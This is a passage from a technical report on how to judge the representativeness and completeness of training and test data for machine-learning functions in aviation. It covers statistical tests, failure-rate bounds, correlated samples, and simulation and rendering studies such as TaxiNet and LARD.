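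If the developer collects 10,000 landings in the same proportions as the table, chi-squared rises tenfold to 12.2 and the data fail. With 1.97 million landings, it would be about 2,400. The limit stays at 5.99, so data in these proportions fail once there are about 4,900 landings. *D* and *V* don't change with the number of landings.

A statistical test that compares a data set with its target will detect any real difference, however small, if the sample is large enough, because random variation shrinks as the sample grows. No operational data set matches its target perfectly, and an assumed target is never exactly right. The test can show that a difference exists, but an assessor also needs to know whether it is large enough to matter.

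Small data sets, by contrast, can pass the test even when a bin is empty. A common rule for the chi-squared test is that every bin should have an expected count of at least five, which the drone developer reaches with 500 landings. If those 500 include 454 on grass, 46 on gravel and none on snow, chi-squared is 5.06 and the data pass. A developer who relies on the test alone therefore has an incentive to stop collecting early.

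EASA and Collins Aerospace ran into several of these difficulties in ForMuLA, the bearing study mentioned earlier. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project compared how long each flight regime (a type of flying, such as climb or cruise) lasted in the data with a normal distribution specified in the ODD. The project mainly used the chi-squared test, but also the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. It also used the related Lilliefors test, which allows for a target whose mean and spread come from the data, and the Anderson-Darling test, a relative that gives more weight to the tails.

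Each test ended in a pass or a fail at a fixed significance level. The project reported that data could fail even when they visibly matched the target, and that changing the significance level changed the result but needed its own justification. Small or empty bins and a limited data set also made the results less reliable. ForMuLA shows that an applicant can carry out the tests that EASA names on a real industrial function, but it tested only one simple feature, and its pass or fail results don't measure the size of a mismatch.

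*D* and *V* avoid the dependence on sample size, but they can miss a shortage of data on rare conditions. Both add up differences over the whole distribution, so a condition that makes up 1% of operation can be almost absent from the data without much effect on either. If the 1,000 drone landings include 908 on grass, 91 on gravel and only one on snow, snow has a tenth of its expected share, yet *D* is 0.014 and *V* is 0.09, both excellent. The chi-squared test rejects this set, with a statistic of 8.2. For a safety claim, the developer should also report each bin's share as a fraction of its target share, at least for the conditions that matter most.

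### The collision-avoidance results

Stefani and colleagues applied their method to the 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters described earlier, for both the vertical and the horizontal function. They chose the target distributions from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions because they aimed to demonstrate the method. A parameter passes if every one of its bins contains a sample and both *D* and *V* are within tolerance, for example rated good or better.

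| Parameter | Target | Bins filled | *D* | *V* as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382, fail | 0.1682, good |
| Vertical: ownship vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507, fail | 0.2357, moderate |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent |
| Horizontal: range to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236, excellent | 0.0212, excellent |
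| Horizontal: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164, fail | 0.2782, moderate |
| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599, fail | 0.5563, fail |
| Horizontal: intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444, excellent | 0.0202, excellent |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019, excellent | 0.0060, excellent |

The relative altitude row shows most clearly that a parameter can have high coverage and still match its target very poorly. The data fill nearly 90% of the bins but lie mostly within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads across the whole range from −2,800 to 2,800 feet. Stefani and colleagues say the match is poor partly because the assumed normal distribution was broad, whereas realistic encounters concentrate near small relative altitudes. Time to closest approach does match its target, but mainly because of how the simulations recorded it.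 In both cases the rating depends at least as much on the assumed distribution as on the encounters.

The rows also come from continuous encounters, so consecutive rows are nearly identical, and the number of independent encounters must be far below 1.97 million. EASA expects independent sampling, and the chi-squared test requires it. Stefani and colleagues assume independence between data sets without assessing it.

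### An inconsistency in the Cramér's V figures

The values of *V* that Stefani and colleagues report don't fit their formula above. For the vertical function's time to closest approach, *V* is 0.0013. With at most 1.97 million samples, chi-squared can be no more than 0.0013² × 1.97 million, or about 3.3. With 100 bins there are 99 degrees of freedom, and the limit at the 5% level is about 123. A value of 3.3 would pass any such test. Yet they report that this parameter failed for every number of bins they tried, with a p-value "many orders of magnitude below" the 5% level.

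The most likely explanation is that they also divided by the degrees of freedom, since their discussion describes *V* as normalised that way. Chi-squared would then be 99 times larger, about 330, which clearly fails. If only the rows inside the 40-second range count, roughly 44% of them judging by the plotted density, chi-squared would be about 145. That still fails, but with a p-value of about 0.002, so the extra factor of 99 may not be the full explanation.

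*D* can be used to check *V* independently, because for small differences it is roughly half of *V*². For range to intruder, the reported *V* implies a *D* of about 0.0002, but the reported *D* is 0.0236, a hundred times larger. Without the extra division, *V* implies a *D* of 0.022, which is very close to the reported value. The same correction gives 0.0018 for the horizontal function's time to closest approach, where the reported value is 0.0019. The values for intruder speed still don't agree after the correction, so something else may have affected that row.

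If the explanation is right, every *V* based on 100 bins is too small by a factor of √99, or almost 10. Intruder speed has 20 bins, so its factor is √19, about 4.4.

| Parameter | *V* as reported | *V* by the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | 0.1682, good | 1.67, fail |
| Vertical: ownship vertical rate | 0.2357, moderate | 2.35, fail |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | 0.0013, excellent | 0.013, excellent |
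| Horizontal: range to intruder | 0.0212, excellent | 0.21, moderate |
| Horizontal: bearing | 0.2782, moderate | 2.77, fail |
| Horizontal: relative heading | 0.5563, fail | 5.54, fail |
| Horizontal: intruder speed | 0.0202, excellent | 0.088, excellent |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | 0.0060, excellent | 0.060, excellent |

Four ratings would get worse. Range to intruder would no longer be rated good or better on both measures, so three of the eight parameters would pass instead of four.

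The correction also removes most of the disagreement between *D* and *V*. Stefani and colleagues attribute that disagreement to empty bins, which raise *D*. They give each empty bin a share of one in a million, because *D* would otherwise be infinite. But at most about one bearing bin in 100 is empty, which adds only 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001), or 0.09, to a *D* of 1.12. The bearing data are therefore far from uniform, and *V* should have reflected that.

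An assessor who finds a value of *V* in a compliance document should ask for the formula and the number of bins. Cohen's conventions apply only to the version without the extra division. With the extra division, a developer could roughly halve *V* for the same broad mismatch by using 400 bins instead of 100.

### Operational proportions or enough dangerous cases

Dangerous conditions are usually rare, so even a perfectly representative data set contains very few of them. An interviewee in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) complained that "edge cases are drowned in the signal of the average". The practitioners in that study used "representativeness" to mean coverage of the situations in which a system must behave safely, which is closer to what EASA calls completeness.

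*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) explains the conflict through the usual definition of risk, exposure multiplied by severity. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the samples, so it accounts for how often a condition occurs but not for how much harm an error in that condition would do. A developer can add severity by giving some errors more weight, or by including more samples of the severe cases, which the paper calls "adjusted exposure". Either way, training no longer reflects how often each condition occurs in operation, and the model may predict danger too often in routine flight. These adjustments also may not help. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes two attempts to reduce the effect of imbalance in the ACAS Xu data, neither of which clearly improved performance on unseen data.

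*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) discusses relaxing the representativeness requirement for training data while keeping it for the final test, and reports that the idea was still very controversial among the working group's members. EASA asks for particular attention to representativeness in the training, validation and test sets, so an applicant who enriches the training data should expect to justify it.

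*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) argues that test data has to contain critical and normal situations in proportion to how often they occur. In the example given, a classifier recognises cats better than dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of mostly cats, 86% on one of mostly dogs, and 90.7% on Germany's actual mix. But Wiesbrock notes that weighting would have corrected the first two results, as it did for the drone landings. The example therefore shows that a developer has to know the operational proportions, not that the test set has to match them.

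The same calculation works for an enriched set of encounters. Suppose the intruder is climbing or descending towards the ownship in 1% of encounters, and the developer tests 5,000 of these and 5,000 routine ones.

| Encounters | Share in operation | Tested | Wrong advice | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Intruder closing vertically | 1% | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
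| All, pooled | | 10,000 | 210 | 2.1% |
| All, weighted by share in operation | | | | 0.24% |

The weighted rate is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 4%, or 0.24%, so the pooled rate is nearly nine times too high. An operational sample of 10,000 would give about the same overall rate, but it would contain only about 100 encounters with a closing intruder and about four errors among them. By chance there could easily be one error or seven, so the developer could hardly tell whether the true error rate in these encounters was 1% or 7%. Enrichment makes the estimate of that rate far more precise, but it widens the margin of error on the overall rate by almost 30% because the sample has fewer routine encounters.

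The separate rates for each region are the most useful figures in the table for an assessor. If the share of closing intruders turns out to be 3%, the assessor can recalculate the overall rate as 0.31% without another test. Separate rates also show when one region has poor results despite a good average. If the safety requirement allowed at most 1% wrong advice in any region, this function would fail despite an overall rate of 0.24%.

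Weighting assumes that the encounters tested within each region are typical of that region. If engineers picked the steepest descents, 4% is the error rate for steep descents, and weighting cannot convert it to the rate for all closing intruders. Keeping two separate test sets, as suggested earlier, avoids this assumption but requires more data.

### What single-parameter tests miss

All the ratings above concern one parameter at a time. Suppose that in operation the ownship climbs in half of all encounters and descends in the other half, that the same is true of the intruder, and that all four combinations are equally common. A data set of 1,000 encounters might contain these:

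| | Intruder climbs | Intruder descends |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship climbs | 495 | 5 |
| Ownship descends | 5 | 495 |

Each aircraft climbs in exactly 500 encounters, so *D* and *V* are zero for both parameters. Every combination is present, so pairwise coverage is 100%. But the aircraft move in opposite directions in 1% of these encounters, compared with half of those in operation, and the altitude gap can close fastest when they do. Across the four combinations, *D* is 1.61 and *V* is 0.98, and both clearly fail. Stefani and colleagues leave joint distributions outside their study and rely on a separate check that combinations are present, so this data set would pass both that check and their check of each parameter's distribution.

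A developer can calculate *D* and *V* for combinations of parameters just as easily, but the number of samples needed grows quickly. Two parameters with 100 bins each have 10,000 combinations, which require at least 50,000 samples if each combination should have five. Three such parameters require at least 5 million. The developer also needs a target share for every combination, which few experts could supply.

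Wiesbrock proposes a way to build such a target with less work. The developer writes a structured description of the environment, gives the frequency of each attribute separately, and describes the dependencies as functions, such as how temperature changes with the season. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution consistent with all of these. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation and uses the result to draw test cases and check training data. The method saves experts from filling in large tables of conditional probabilities, but they still have to know which attributes depend on each other. If they overlook a dependency between the two aircraft's vertical rates, the computed target will be wrong, and checking the individual frequencies won't reveal the error.

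The methods above don't work on images, which have too many dimensions unless someone first reduces them to a few labelled features. For such data, EASA describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that takes a whole data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. This probability has to be high for data sets that come from that distribution and low for those that don't. The check needs no labels, which makes it easy to run. However, the developer has to supply unsuitable data to show that the discriminator gives them a low probability, and a discriminator that rejects night-time photographs may still accept a set in which fog and low sun never occur together.

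## How much data a failure-rate claim needs

If a test set matches operation, a developer can use it to put an upper limit on how often the function will fail in service, which a coverage count can't do. The limit depends on how many independent samples the developer tested and how many failed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a function fails on a share *p* of the inputs it receives in operation, and the developer tests it on *n* inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a test without failures, the developer can rule out with 95% confidence any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p* the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *p* is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 2.996/*n*. Statisticians round this to 3/*n* and call it the rule of three.

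Three hundred failure-free landings therefore show that the drone's landing detector fails on less than 1% of landings. Showing a failure rate below 0.01% takes 30,000. If the detector fails on one landing, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the developer needs 47,000 landings to show the same limit. With two failures, the 3 becomes 6.3.

The rule also links the number of samples required per bin, for which EASA sets no value, to a failure rate. A bin with 100 failure-free samples supports a failure-rate limit of 3% under that bin's conditions, while the 50 snow landings required earlier, if all are failure-free, support a limit of only about 6%. A developer can calculate the number of samples each bin needs from the failure rate that is tolerable there, which is a better way to set the threshold than choosing a round number.

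Testing several models on the same data weakens the result, because it gives poor models more chances to pass by luck. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report of EASA's second project with Daedalean, warns that such comparisons may invalidate the guarantees unless developers control them carefully. If the developer picks one of 100 finished models, a safe correction is to divide the 5% by 100, which raises the 3 to 7.6. This correction does not cover models that the team changed after seeing the results.

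### One failure in a billion flight hours

For civil airliners, the most quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate it. The requirement is not excessive, since Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That implies the fleet would fly about 100 million hours in its entire service life, so the test would need 30 times as many. The requirement formally excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers treat other risks quantitatively.

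Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait more than 1.1 million years on average to see one failure in a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from a test with no failures. After *t* hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another *t* hours without failing. After a thousand such hours, its chance of running another million without failing is about 0.1%.

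Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't help much, because the frequent faults show up first. From failure data on six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Learned functions add a further difficulty because developers usually repair them by retraining, which can change the output for any input. Test hours accumulated before the repair are therefore weak evidence about the new model.

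Faster computers have made the number of tests less of an obstacle. VerticalCAS issues one advisory a second, so three billion hours amount to about 11 trillion inputs. A computer that evaluates a million inputs a second, which is realistic for networks this small, would finish in about four months. But the developer would depend on the simulator to produce encounters in the right proportions, and on an automatic check to recognise bad advice. In their retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that this is true of simulated testing in general. Once the number of tests is no longer the constraint, doubts about the test equipment and the check on the answers limit the claim.

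### Ways to claim more than testing shows

Some readers took the 1993 argument to mean that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had not set such a limit, and that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. A developer can try to add evidence from other sources or require less of the learned component.

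*Prior evidence* helps only if it is already strong. In one Bayesian calculation, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed that figure before testing. A good development record doesn't justify that belief. If a method has succeeded in all *n* previous uses and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes. Few organisations have even ten comparable learned functions in service.

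How much *redundancy* helps depends on whether the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and the system takes a majority vote once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same data set share its gaps, which is an obvious reason for them to fail together.

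*A monitored architecture* allows the component a higher failure rate. Durand and colleagues accept a rate as high as 10⁻⁴ per approach from a network that detects runways, because conventional software checks whether its outputs are geometrically consistent and compares the resulting position with other navigation sources. Demonstrating this rate takes 30,000 failure-free approaches. The cargo airline in their example operates more than 400 flights a week, so it could record that many in about a year and a half, though someone would still have to check each one.

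But the developer now needs evidence about the monitor. Suppose the system may give an undetected wrong position once in ten million approaches, and the network fails once in 10,000. The monitor may then miss at most one in 1,000 of the network's failures. To show this, it has to catch 3,000 network failures in a row. Collecting that many would take 30 million approaches, the same number needed to test the whole system directly. The developer can instead inject artificial failures if there are good grounds for thinking they resemble real ones.

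Littlewood and Strigini also see advantages in arguing for a probability of perfection, particularly where a complex channel is paired with a simpler one. If the evidence justifies 99% confidence that the monitor catches *every* dangerous output, the system's failure rate is at most 1% of 10⁻⁴, or one in a million approaches. The two figures can be multiplied because whether the monitor is perfect doesn't vary from one approach to the next. However, perfection requires much more than bug-free code, since a monitor that correctly implements a geometric check will still accept a geometrically plausible taxiway.

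Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but is unlikely to be practical in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. A developer who does only what a standard requires may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk. This seems a fair description of the situation for a learned component with a target of 10⁻⁴.

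### Generalisation bounds

In objective LM-04, EASA asks the applicant for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap is the difference between the error rate measured in development and the error rate expected in operation. A generalisation bound is a statement that this gap is smaller than a tolerance *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. EASA treats complete and representative data as a prerequisite for deriving a bound. It takes much of this from its first joint report with Daedalean.

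The simplest bound uses a test set and ignores how the model works. If the developer fixes the model before drawing *n* independent test samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²)

Setting the right side to 5% gives *n* = ln(40)/(2*ε*²). Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point therefore takes about 18,400 samples. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many, or about 1.8 million.

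Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to showing that failures are rare, because it allows for as much random variation as an error rate near 50% would have. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁴ from a test without failures takes about 150 million samples with Hoeffding's inequality and 30,000 with the rule of three. An applicant who uses Hoeffding's inequality for a safety target may give up on a claim that the data would support.

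Other bounds start from the training error, which saves collecting a separate test set. They are harder to obtain because the developer chose the model to fit those same data. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the bound then has to hold for many candidate models at once. The classical version, which EASA quotes, is:

gap < √((*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*)

Here *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family of models can produce. The figures below assume that *d* equals the number of parameters, which is probably an underestimate for most networks. One VerticalCAS network has about 2,900 parameters, so a million training examples give a gap of up to 14 percentage points. A network with ten million parameters would need about 1.2 trillion examples for a gap of at most one point.

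The formula is so loose because it covers every possible distribution of inputs and every network the architecture could represent, including those that memorise their training data. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that alternative bounds based on the size of the weights often grow exponentially with depth or with the size of the weights in each layer. This makes them vacuous, meaning that they permit an error rate of 100%. The MLEAP Consortium warns that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who used them to choose a model might choose a worse one.

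Work from 2026 has produced much tighter figures. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) train a simpler surrogate model with a tight error bound, then measure how often it disagrees with the real network on unlabelled inputs. If the surrogate's error is at most 3% and the two disagree on at most 2% of inputs, the network's error is at most 5%. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a surrogate that needs no training of its own. It gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer.

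On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Göring and colleagues obtained a limit of 12.4% for a network trained from scratch. For a classifier built on a network that others had trained on different images, the limit was 1.4% and the measured error 0.9%. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the corresponding limit was 23.1% and the measured error 20.9%.

These bounds are tight enough to be useful for error rates of a few per cent, but not for safety targets. The 1.4% figure comes from about 10,000 held-out images. Even if the classifier made no errors on that many images, the formula couldn't give a limit below about 0.14%, whereas the rule of three would give 0.03%. For networks trained from scratch, one of the best limits was still 8 percentage points above the measured error. With 10,000 labelled test images, Hoeffding's inequality would determine the error rate to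 within 1.4 points. The new methods are therefore most useful when inputs are easy to collect but expensive to label, as with video from routine flights. Most applicants will probably still meet LM-04 with a large test set, which EASA accepts as an alternative.

### How often the next input will be of a new kind

A failure count gives no direct information about conditions absent from the sample. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses how often such conditions will turn up:

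chance that the next input is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ sample size

If a frame is the only one of its kind in the data, it would have been new to the rest of the data. The share of such frames is a good estimate of the chance that the next frame will be of a kind not yet seen.

Suppose a developer sorts a million frames into kinds, such as the bins of the ODD, and finds 2,000 kinds with a single frame each. The estimate is then that 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.2%, of new frames will be of a kind missing from the data. If the target is one failure in 10,000 frames, that 0.2% is 20 times the allowed failure rate. The function would have to be right on at least 95% of frames of unseen kinds, even if it never failed on the others.

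Unlike a coverage figure, this estimate gives little weight to empty bins that operation will rarely reach. But it depends just as much on how the developer defines a kind. Merging bins reduces the number of kinds seen only once, and a variable missing from the description can't create a new kind. The estimate is also meaningless for data collected to fill a quota. If every bin has at least 100 samples by design, no kind occurs only once and the estimate is zero, whatever happens in operation.

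### Correlated frames and the effective sample

All these calculations need independent samples from the distribution met in operation. Consecutive video frames are far from independent. At ten frames a second, a million frames take only 28 hours to record. If the function makes no errors in that time, the rule of three supports only a limit of about one failure every nine hours. A limit of three failures per million frames would require the frames to be independent.

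Survey statisticians handle grouped samples with an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative:

effective size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of frames per flight and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same flight. The correlation is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if all the frames in a flight succeed or fail together.

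The test set that Durand and colleagues describe has 3,488 images from nine flights, or about 388 per flight. They never put images from the same landing in both the training and test sets, which protects the test from leakage but doesn't make the test images independent of each other. They estimate the failure rate by simulation, not from these images. If a developer did use the images and found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would depend heavily on *ρ*.

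| Correlation within a flight | Effective sample | 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,488 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15% |
| 1 | 9 | 28% |

Even a weak correlation between failures makes the effective sample size much smaller than the number of frames. A test without failures gives no way to estimate that correlation, so the cautious choice is to count flights rather than frames. Recording more frames from the same nine flights would barely change the result.

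Hoeffding's inequality and the surrogate bounds have the same problem. The effect on the Good-Turing estimate is less obvious. An aircraft that flies once through an unusual haze may record 600 frames of it, so the haze doesn't count as a kind seen once, even though it occurred in only one flight. The developer should instead count the kinds that occurred in only one flight and divide by the number of flights. If six kinds each occurred in only one of 20 flights, the next flight will contain 0.3 new kinds on average.

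### What happens when the distribution moves

The earlier tests of representativeness can show that data matched a target, but operating conditions may change afterwards. Suppose the drone's operator moves north, so that snow rises from 1% of landings to 10%, grass falls from 90% to 81%, and nothing else changes. The developer has only the overall results and doesn't know which surfaces the failures occurred on.

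| Evidence from the old mix | Old figure | Worst case in the new mix |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three: 30,000 landings, no failures | At most 0.01% fail | 0.1% |
| Hoeffding: 18,400 landings, 2% failed | At most 3% fail | 12% |
| Good-Turing: 0.2% of landings of an unseen kind | 0.2% unseen | 2% |

The first and last figures rise tenfold if all the failures, or all the unseen kinds, involve snow. The Hoeffding figure rises by nine points, because every snow landing might fail. A limit of 3% from a complexity or surrogate bound would rise in the same way. Separate results for each surface would give a much better answer, as the weighted error rates did earlier.

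None of this works for a condition that testing never included. If 5% of landings are on ice and the test set had none, every ice landing could fail, so the overall failure rate could be 5% no matter how many landings on grass were tested. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point about ordinary software in 1993, writing that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

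Göring and colleagues report that their certificate "extends to distribution shift" because it also gives limits below 100% on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of similar photographs. An applicant cannot infer from this that a limit obtained on ImageNet carries over to a different distribution. Göring and colleagues built a new nearest-neighbour classifier from ImageNet-V2 images and evaluated it on other images from the same collection, so the samples were again independent and from the right distribution. They attribute the wider margin, about 5.5 points instead of 2.2, to the harder setting, but their formula gives almost exactly that margin for the 2,000 images they used for evaluation, a fifth of the collection.

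## Finding missing cases before release and in service

No calculation on a test set can account for a condition that the set lacks, so developers have to search for such conditions. A list of uncovered bins helps only with parameters already in the ODD. Developers can also search in simulation, render images of rare conditions, and monitor the function in service. These methods differ mostly in whether they can find a case that nobody thought to describe.

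### Searching in simulation: TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and angle from the images of a wing-mounted camera, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for conditions in which the aircraft would stray further than this. Boeing did not tell its partners at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they could not aim the search at known gaps in the training data.

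They used VerifAI, the toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues introduced in *VERIFAI* (2019). The developer describes a space of conditions, and VerifAI picks points in it, runs a simulation for each and scores the result. For TaxiNet, the space had six parameters: the aircraft's position along the runway, its position across it, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. Each run placed the aircraft on the same runway in the X-Plane flight simulator and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so a run succeeded if the aircraft came within 1.5 metres of the line in the first ten seconds and then stayed within that distance. The score also records the margin of success or failure, so a search can move towards conditions in which the system does badly.

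In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet succeeded 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway altogether. Plotting the score against each parameter exposed several causes:

- *Dim light.* TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning.
- *An intersection.* The aircraft veered off the runway if it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines.
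- *The aircraft's own shadow.* On clear afternoons the shadow moves across the camera image, and performance fluctuated with it.

Fremont and colleagues confirmed the effect of the shadow by switching off shadows in the simulator, which made the fluctuations disappear. They also gave the controller the true offset and angle instead of the network's estimates. The runs that had failed now succeeded, so the fault lay in the network.

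The search varied the time of day and the cloud but had no parameter for the shadow. X-Plane drew the shadow from those two settings, and the test of success depended only on where the aircraft went. A search can therefore expose a cause that nobody listed, as long as the simulator models it and some listed parameter changes it. This search could not have exposed trouble with a dirty lens or another airport's markings, because no parameter affected them.

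A cause also has to take up enough of the search space for random runs to be likely to find it. The intersection accounts for about 150 of the 2,000 metres, so roughly 300 of the 4,000 random runs would have started there. But 4,000 random runs would have a 67% chance of missing a fault that affected only one run in 10,000.

VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler reduces this problem by drawing more samples near the worst results so far. On a retrained TaxiNet, it took about 1,200 runs to learn a distribution with 79% of its probability between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway. Nearly all the rest lay between 1,200 and 1,400 metres or in the first 200, which left about 1% for the remaining 1,400 metres. A developer who relied on this sampler alone could easily miss a second, narrower fault elsewhere.

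### What retraining on the failures achieved

Fremont and colleagues trained several new versions of the network and tested them in the same way.

| Training images | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% |
| New set, drawn at random from the search space | 82% |
| New set, spread evenly over the search space | 83% |
| New set, concentrated on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% |
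| Random set plus 20% more random images | 85% |
| Random set plus 20% from the failures that the sampler found | 82% |
| Random set plus 20% from the intersection | 73% |

Most of the improvement came from broader data rather than targeting. The concentrated set gave the best overall results, with the aircraft leaving the runway in only 0.5% of runs. But it was no larger than the original set, so it had more images of the weak spots and fewer of everything else. The stretch from 400 to 1,200 metres supplied 10% of the images instead of 40%, and away from the weak spots, the network trained on the concentrated set did worse than the two trained on evenly drawn sets.

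Adding intersection images to the random set raised their share from 10% to about 25% and lowered the success rate by nine points. A developer who adds data to fix one fault therefore has to repeat all the tests, including those the function had already passed.

These percentages are not failure rates in service. Aircraft seldom start taxiing 8 metres off the centreline at an angle of 30 degrees, and the new networks were trained and tested on the same simulated runway.

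### Rendering the missing images

Once a developer knows that a condition is missing, a simulator can also supply the data. Hirschle and colleagues call this coverage-driven generation when a coverage measure determines what to generate next. If each sample fills one combination, targeted generation needs 76,416 samples to fill the 76,416 VerticalCAS combinations, whereas random generation would need about 900,000 on average. But because a targeted generator fills every bin by design, full coverage is no evidence that its output is realistic or that the bins describe the right things.

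Runway detection is the best-documented test of realism. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides 14,433 training images of 32 runways, all rendered with Google Earth Studio from satellite photographs. Its test set has 2,221 more rendered images and 103 frames from videos of real landings. Google does not disclose how it combines and adapts the photographs, and the paper warns that this could introduce biases. As evidence of quality, *LARD* and *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) each show a real frame beside its rendered replica and note a great similarity in the runway's surroundings. This is weak evidence because a network may respond to differences that people do not notice.

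Rendered data can also miss the intended domain. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked 12,212 LARD training images against the approach cone, which limits the aircraft's distance, two approach angles, roll, pitch and yaw. Only 64% were inside it. Occasional overshoots in each parameter are enough to cause this. If each of the six is independently within its range in 93% of images, all six will be in range in only 65%.

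Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, rendered the same aircraft positions with five tools: Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. They trained one detector on each source and others on combinations, then tested every detector on all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the others, while training on all five sources gave the best average. Detectors learn the peculiarities of a renderer. The test images were all rendered too, so these results do not show how well any of the detectors would work in a real landing.

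Removing faulty images from a generated dataset can create new gaps in coverage. With about 980 runways and 30 images per runway from each of five tools, Bougacha and colleagues could have had about 147,000 images, but only about 110,000 remained after quality control. Some of the rejected images placed the aircraft inside a hillside or below the ground, so airports in hilly terrain probably lost a larger share of their images than other airports did. Developers should measure coverage on the cleaned data rather than on the list of requested scenarios.

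Rendering makes it easy to add cases just beyond the edge of the ODD. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD found 4,632 of 8,178 runways slightly outside it, while one trained on both kinds found 7,808. The second detector scored lower when only runways inside the ODD counted as correct, because its extra detections then became false alarms.

### From rendered images to real ones

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports for training and used X-Plane to render 10,000 synthetic images from 199 airports, half of them at night. They tested on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight other airports, and measured performance by average precision, out of 100.

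| Training images | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Rendered | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with training that makes real and rendered runways look alike to the network | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Rendered images nearly tripled the night score, even though the training data included no real night images. But filling the night bins with rendered images still left the best night score almost 24 points below the best day score. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the rendered night scenes, because Chigot and colleagues give only daytime scores for the detectors they trained on rendered daytime images alone.

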